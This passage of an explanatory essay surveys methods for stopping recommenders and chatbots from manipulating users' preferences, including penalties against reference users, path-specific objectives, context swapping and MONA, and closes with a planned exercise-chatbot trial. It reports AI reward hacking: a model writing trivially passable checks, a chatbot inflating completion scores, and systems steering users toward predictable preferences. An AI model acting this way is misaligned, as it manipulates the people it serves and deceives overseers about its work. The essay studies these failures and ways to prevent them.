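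4. It trains the recommender again with a penalty for departing from these references.

The departure is the difference between what the chosen items are worth to the changed user and what they would be worth to the reference user:

D = Σ E[uₜ·xₜ − uₜˢᵃᶠᵉ·xₜ].

If the reference is the user's initial preferences, each political post in the example adds 3 − 1 = 2 to the total. A feed that showed cooking posts and didn't change the user's preferences would add nothing.

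Penalising this difference means that the reward also counts the items' value to the reference users. With the equal weights the researchers used, the recommender tries to maximise the combined value of its items to the current user (real-time reward), the initial user (initial reward) and the user who would have had a random feed (a version of natural-shift reward). For the two invented insurance programmes, coaching drivers to keep their distance would score 15 + 12 + 12 = 39, against 30 for leaving them alone. Penalising late nights would score 11 + 4 + 4 = 19, also against 30. The combined objective therefore favours coaching, which drivers want from the start, over leaving them alone, but does not favour the late-night penalty, which they come to like only afterwards.

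### What the penalty achieved

Carroll, Dragan and colleagues tested the method on simulated users, whose true preferences they could check. They designed these users to drift toward preferences that the feed made easy to satisfy, and to be more predictable when they held certain preferences. A recommender trained to maximise long-term engagement pushed users toward preferences that made them more predictable. A recommender trained to maximise engagement only at the next step did the same, but less strongly.

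| Recommender | Value to current user (engagement) | Value to initial user | Value to random-feed user | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Next step only, no penalty | 5.71 | 1.99 | 2.01 | 9.69 |
| Long-term, no penalty | 7.49 | −0.08 | −1.09 | 6.33 |
| Next step only, with penalty | 6.20 | 3.61 | 3.10 | 12.90 |
| Long-term, with penalty | 5.28 | 6.21 | 4.57 | 16.05 |

The penalty kept users' preferences much closer to both references. It also cut the long-term recommender's engagement by 30%. The paper calls this a "slight expense", but a company might disagree. The sum rose from 6.33 to 16.05, which is less impressive given that the researchers had trained the system to raise that sum.

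For these results, the researchers used the true rules for how the simulated users changed. A real company would have only the network's estimates. When the researchers trained the penalised recommender on those estimates, it did almost as well, with a true sum of 15.52.

### When the model of the user is wrong

The network was least accurate about the most harmful recommender. For the long-term system trained on its estimates without a penalty, it estimated the sum at 7.17, when the true figure was 3.36. For the penalised system, it estimated 15.15, close to the true figure of 15.52. This is probably because a system that changes people in new ways also creates situations unlike those in the network's training data. The network still ranked the two systems correctly, but a company that approved any system with an estimated score above 5 would have released the harmful one.

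Real people are harder to predict. In *The Hidden Puppet Master* (Shen, Luvsanchultem and colleagues, 2026), 1,035 people in the US and UK asked GPT-4o for everyday advice, such as whether to start investing. In some conversations, GPT-4o had a hidden aim, either harmful or benign. Participants rated a related belief from 0 to 100 before and after the conversation. Four language models then predicted each person's second rating from the first rating and the conversation.

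The predicted changes correlated with the real ones at between 0.38 and 0.46. But the typical error (the root mean square) was 20 to 22 points, and the real changes had a standard deviation of about 22, so predicting the average change for everyone would have been nearly as accurate. Details of people's backgrounds and personalities didn't consistently help. The models were also given the finished conversation, which a company testing an unreleased chatbot would also have to simulate. However, nobody had trained these models on earlier belief changes, so a specialised model might do better.

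Checking for manipulative wording can't replace measuring how people's beliefs change, because a chatbot can use a manipulative phrase that persuades nobody, or change someone's mind without using one. Shen and colleagues tried nine measures from existing tools for detecting manipulation and similar tactics. Eight had no significant relationship with how far people's beliefs moved, and the ninth had a correlation of only 0.14.

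The other main weakness is the choice of reference, since even a random feed influences people. Carroll, Dragan and colleagues accept that their method will penalise some harmless recommenders, because no list of safe shifts is complete. If a chatbot were meant to help people enjoy exercise, both references would describe someone who doesn't yet enjoy it, so the method would penalise the chatbot for succeeding.

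### Removing the credit for changing someone

Farquhar, Carey and Everitt (2022), in *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives*, change what the system gets credit for. They call part of a system's environment "delicate" if designers can't easily say which changes to reward and if deliberate attempts to influence it can easily do harm. Political beliefs are one example. For a feed, the causal diagram has two routes from a recommendation to a click:

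- recommendation → click
- recommendation → user's later preferences → later clicks

Ordinary reinforcement learning gives a system credit both for satisfying the user's preferences and for changing them in ways that raise its reward. A path-specific objective removes the credit for changing them. It scores each action a as if the user's preferences, Z, had developed as they would have under some default action, ā. The ordinary score is U(a, Z(a)), and the path-specific score is U(a, Z(ā)).

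Suppose a user clicks on cooking posts 40% of the time and on political posts 30% of the time, but seeing one political post raises the rate for political posts to 60%. Over two posts, showing politics twice gets 0.3 + 0.6 = 0.9 clicks on average, while showing cooking twice gets 0.8, so an ordinary learner shows politics. With cooking as the default, the path-specific objective scores the second political post at 0.3, because that is how often the unchanged user would have clicked. Showing politics twice now scores 0.6 and showing cooking twice still scores 0.8, so the system shows cooking.

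The system can still respond to changes it didn't seek. If an election makes the user more interested in politics, it can show more political content. In one of the paper's examples, a person blocks an agent's shortcut to an ice cream. An ordinary agent pushes the person into a river, while a path-specific one takes the longer route. But if the person ends up in the river by accident, the path-specific agent takes the shortcut, since removing its incentive to push someone in doesn't give it an incentive to rescue them.

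The researchers tested the method on the toy news site that Krueger and colleagues had built. They tried three ways of estimating how preferences would have developed by default, and all three reduced the drift in users' interests by similar amounts. Accuracy fell only slightly, and training time increased by less than 15%.

But users' interests still drifted. Even random recommendations change these simulated users, and an accurate recommender changes them faster by repeatedly showing the same topics. The method is therefore safe only if the delicate part of the environment is "stable", meaning that unintended influence is unlikely to do harm. Farquhar, Carey and Everitt suggest that political views may be fairly stable, since people already hear arguments from many sides. That is plausible for people who read widely, but less so for those who get most of their news from one feed.

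The method also needs a model of the user, because no experiment can isolate the effect along one path beyond a single step. And it removes good incentives along with bad ones. Sahbane (2023) notes in *Experiments with Detecting and Mitigating AI Deception* that when designers use path-specific objectives to prevent deception, the system also won't try to persuade, teach or coordinate with the person. An AI exercise coach trained this way would have no incentive to encourage its users.

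### Moving learners between users

Krueger and colleagues tried a method that needs no model of the user. In context swapping, several learners train at once in separate copies of the environment and regularly trade places. If a learner gives up some reward now to make its users easier to predict, it will have moved to another copy before it can benefit, and a competing learner will get the more predictable users.

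Swapping learners between environments worked in the simplest tests. In the prisoner's dilemma, it reduced cooperation with one's future self nearly to the level seen with ordinary training, although some small populations still cooperated up to 20% of the time. It failed on the toy news site. When Farquhar, Carey and Everitt repeated that experiment, they found that swapping slowed learning at first, which reduced the drift. Later it made the recommenders more accurate, and the drift ended up larger than without swapping. Learners also return to the same environment after a full rotation, so swapping weakens the incentive but doesn't remove it.

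### Tests on language models

Researchers have since tried similar ideas on language models. Abdulhai, Cheng and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating & Reducing Deceptive Dialogue From Language Models with Multi-turn RL*, trained a small Llama model to play a seller who wants a buyer to visit a house. Another language model played the buyer. They penalized the seller according to how much less accurate the buyer's beliefs about the house were at the end of the conversation than at the start.

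The standard version of the model, already trained to follow instructions, scored 0.49 on this measure. Reinforcement learning with the penalty lowered the score to 0.11, but success at the sales task fell from 0.53 to 0.40. A simpler method, fine-tuning on filtered conversations, lowered the score to 0.25 and kept task success at 0.52. It may be a better choice for a company that needs the model to sell houses.

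The penalty works here because people's beliefs about a house's size can be compared with its true size. There is no correct amount for a person to like politics or exercise, so the method can reduce false beliefs more easily than unwanted changes in taste.

Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025), in *MONA*, used Google's Gemini 1.5 Flash to test another way of removing incentives. Their method gives the system credit for the immediate result of each step and for an overseer's judgment of how useful the step will be later, but not for the later reward itself. In one test, a model wrote checks for a program and then the program itself. With ordinary reinforcement learning, it learned to write checks that were trivial to pass. With MONA, it earned a lower measured reward but wrote programs that did better on separate, high-quality checks.

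MONA blocks plans that need several steps. The researchers say it can't stop flattery, because a flattering answer earns its reward at once. It also fails if the overseer judges steps by their results, and the model can still try to impress the overseer. The researchers advised against using it on the systems of the time, since it may prevent a model from finding good strategies that people don't understand. In a small follow-up, *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox*, Heath (2026) replaced a perfect overseer with a learned one in a simple grid world. The agent never cheated, but it did the intended task only 11.9% of the time, compared with 99.9% with the perfect overseer. The agent may not have learned enough, because training was very short.

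Ordinary safety training doesn't reliably reduce unwanted influence. *Safety Training Modulates Harmful Misalignment Under On-Policy RL* (2026) studied reinforcement learning with simulated users whose approval a model can game, and found that safety training could help or hurt depending on how the researchers designed the environment. Harmfulness explained only part of what the simulated users rewarded. Those who wanted encouragement gave lower scores to answers that hedged or deflected, and higher scores to answers that asked questions.

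### A field test for an exercise chatbot

Most of these methods depend on a simulated user or an overseer who may be wrong, so a company also has to measure what happens to real people. A chatbot company could use both random assignment and an outcome that isn't part of the score. The insurance studies had one or the other, but not both on a large enough scale.

Take a chatbot that suggests five 40-minute workouts a week and learns from the share that users mark as done. (All the figures for this test are invented.) The company would proceed as follows:

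1. Recruit 3,000 people and ask how much they exercise, how much they enjoy it and which changes they would welcome.
2. Randomly give 1,000 of them the learning chatbot, 1,000 a frozen copy that doesn't learn from completed workouts, and 1,000 no chatbot until the study ends.
3. Have everyone wear an activity monitor with no display, whose data the chatbot never receives.
4. Run the chatbots for 12 weeks, and keep measuring people who stop using them.
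5. Switch both chatbots off and measure for another 12 weeks.
6. Repeat the questions at the end of each period, then give everyone a fitness test some months after they have returned the monitors.

The frozen copy makes it possible to test whether learning from the score adds any influence of its own, which the insurance programmes couldn't do. The final fitness test checks whether any improvement lasts once nobody is being recorded. Twelve weeks may be too short. Hohnhold and O'Brien (2015) warn in *Focus on the Long-Term*, a paper from Google, that the effect during an online experiment doesn't always predict the effect once users have adapted to a product.

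If weekly exercise has a standard deviation of 90 minutes, the company has an 80% chance of detecting a difference of about 11 minutes between groups of 1,000.

### Reading the results

Suppose the share of workouts marked as done goes up. The other measurements would help explain why:

| Explanation | Monitored exercise, compared with the no-chatbot group | What else the company would find |
|---|---|---|
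| Service: the suggestions fit what people already do | Same | The monitor confirms the workouts, and people find planning easier |
| Selection: people who skip workouts leave | Same | Those who stay complete no more than they did at first |
| Real change: people exercise more | Higher | The period after switch-off shows whether it lasts |
| Gaming: the score rises without the exercise | Same | The monitor shows no workout at the marked time, or the suggestions have shrunk to a two-minute walk |

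The company has to count everyone it assigned to the chatbot, including those who left. Otherwise, selection would also raise the average on the monitor.

A real result would probably be a mixture. Say half of the 1,000 chatbot users complete 60% of their workouts at the start and the other half complete 20%, for an average of 40%. By week 12, 200 of the less active half have left, and the remaining 800 mark an average of 60% as done. The company sees a rise of 20 points.

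Those 800 people had started at 45%, so selection accounts for 5 points. Gaming accounts for another 5, which come from workouts that don't appear on the monitors. That leaves 10 points of real workouts. Ten percent of 200 suggested minutes is 20 minutes a week for each remaining user, or 16 minutes averaged over all 1,000. But the monitors show that the chatbot group exercises only 12 minutes a week more than the group without one. If people who stopped using the chatbot exercise as much as they would have anyway, a quarter of the new workouts replaced exercise people would have done without the chatbot. Service therefore accounts for 2.5 points and real change for 7.5.

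Researchers can learn more about those 12 minutes by following people after the chatbot is switched off. If the 12 minutes disappear, the chatbot was helping people only while it ran. If they last but people enjoy exercise no more than before, habit is the most likely explanation. If people also enjoy exercise more than the untreated group does, their preferences have probably changed, though some may be overstating their enjoyment to please the makers of a friendly coach.

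*Bloom* (2025) measured activity and enjoyment in a four-week randomised trial of 54 people using an exercise app with or without a language-model coach. Both groups became more active, and the proportion meeting recommended weekly levels doubled. The coach brought no visible advantage in activity, but people who had it reported enjoying exercise more and believing more strongly in its benefits. The trial had no group without the app, so it can't show how much of the extra activity the app caused. With about 27 people per group, it could reliably detect only a large difference between the two versions.

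A test of a system that learns may be closer. *MoveMentor* (Vandelanotte, Trost and colleagues, 2025) describes a plan for a randomised trial of an exercise assistant that uses both reinforcement learning and a language model.

### Why the test can't settle legitimacy

Two chatbots could produce the same 12 minutes of exercise in different ways. One might help people find a sport they like and remind them of goals they had set themselves, while the other might have learned that people complete more workouts after a remark about their weight. Users of both could still be exercising three months later and say they were glad of it. Someone would have to read the conversations to tell the chatbots apart, and judge them by a stated standard, such as whether the chatbot could comfortably explain its methods to the user.

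Knowing beforehand that someone wanted to enjoy exercise more doesn't settle this, since they may still object to the method.

An average can also hide harm to a few people. If the chatbot drove 20 of its 1,000 users to exercise an extra 200 minutes a week despite injuries, the group's average would rise by 4 minutes, and the chatbot would look more successful. The company would have to check the largest individual changes as well as the average, and ask users about injuries. It would still have to decide how much harm to those 20 people is justified by the benefit to everyone else.
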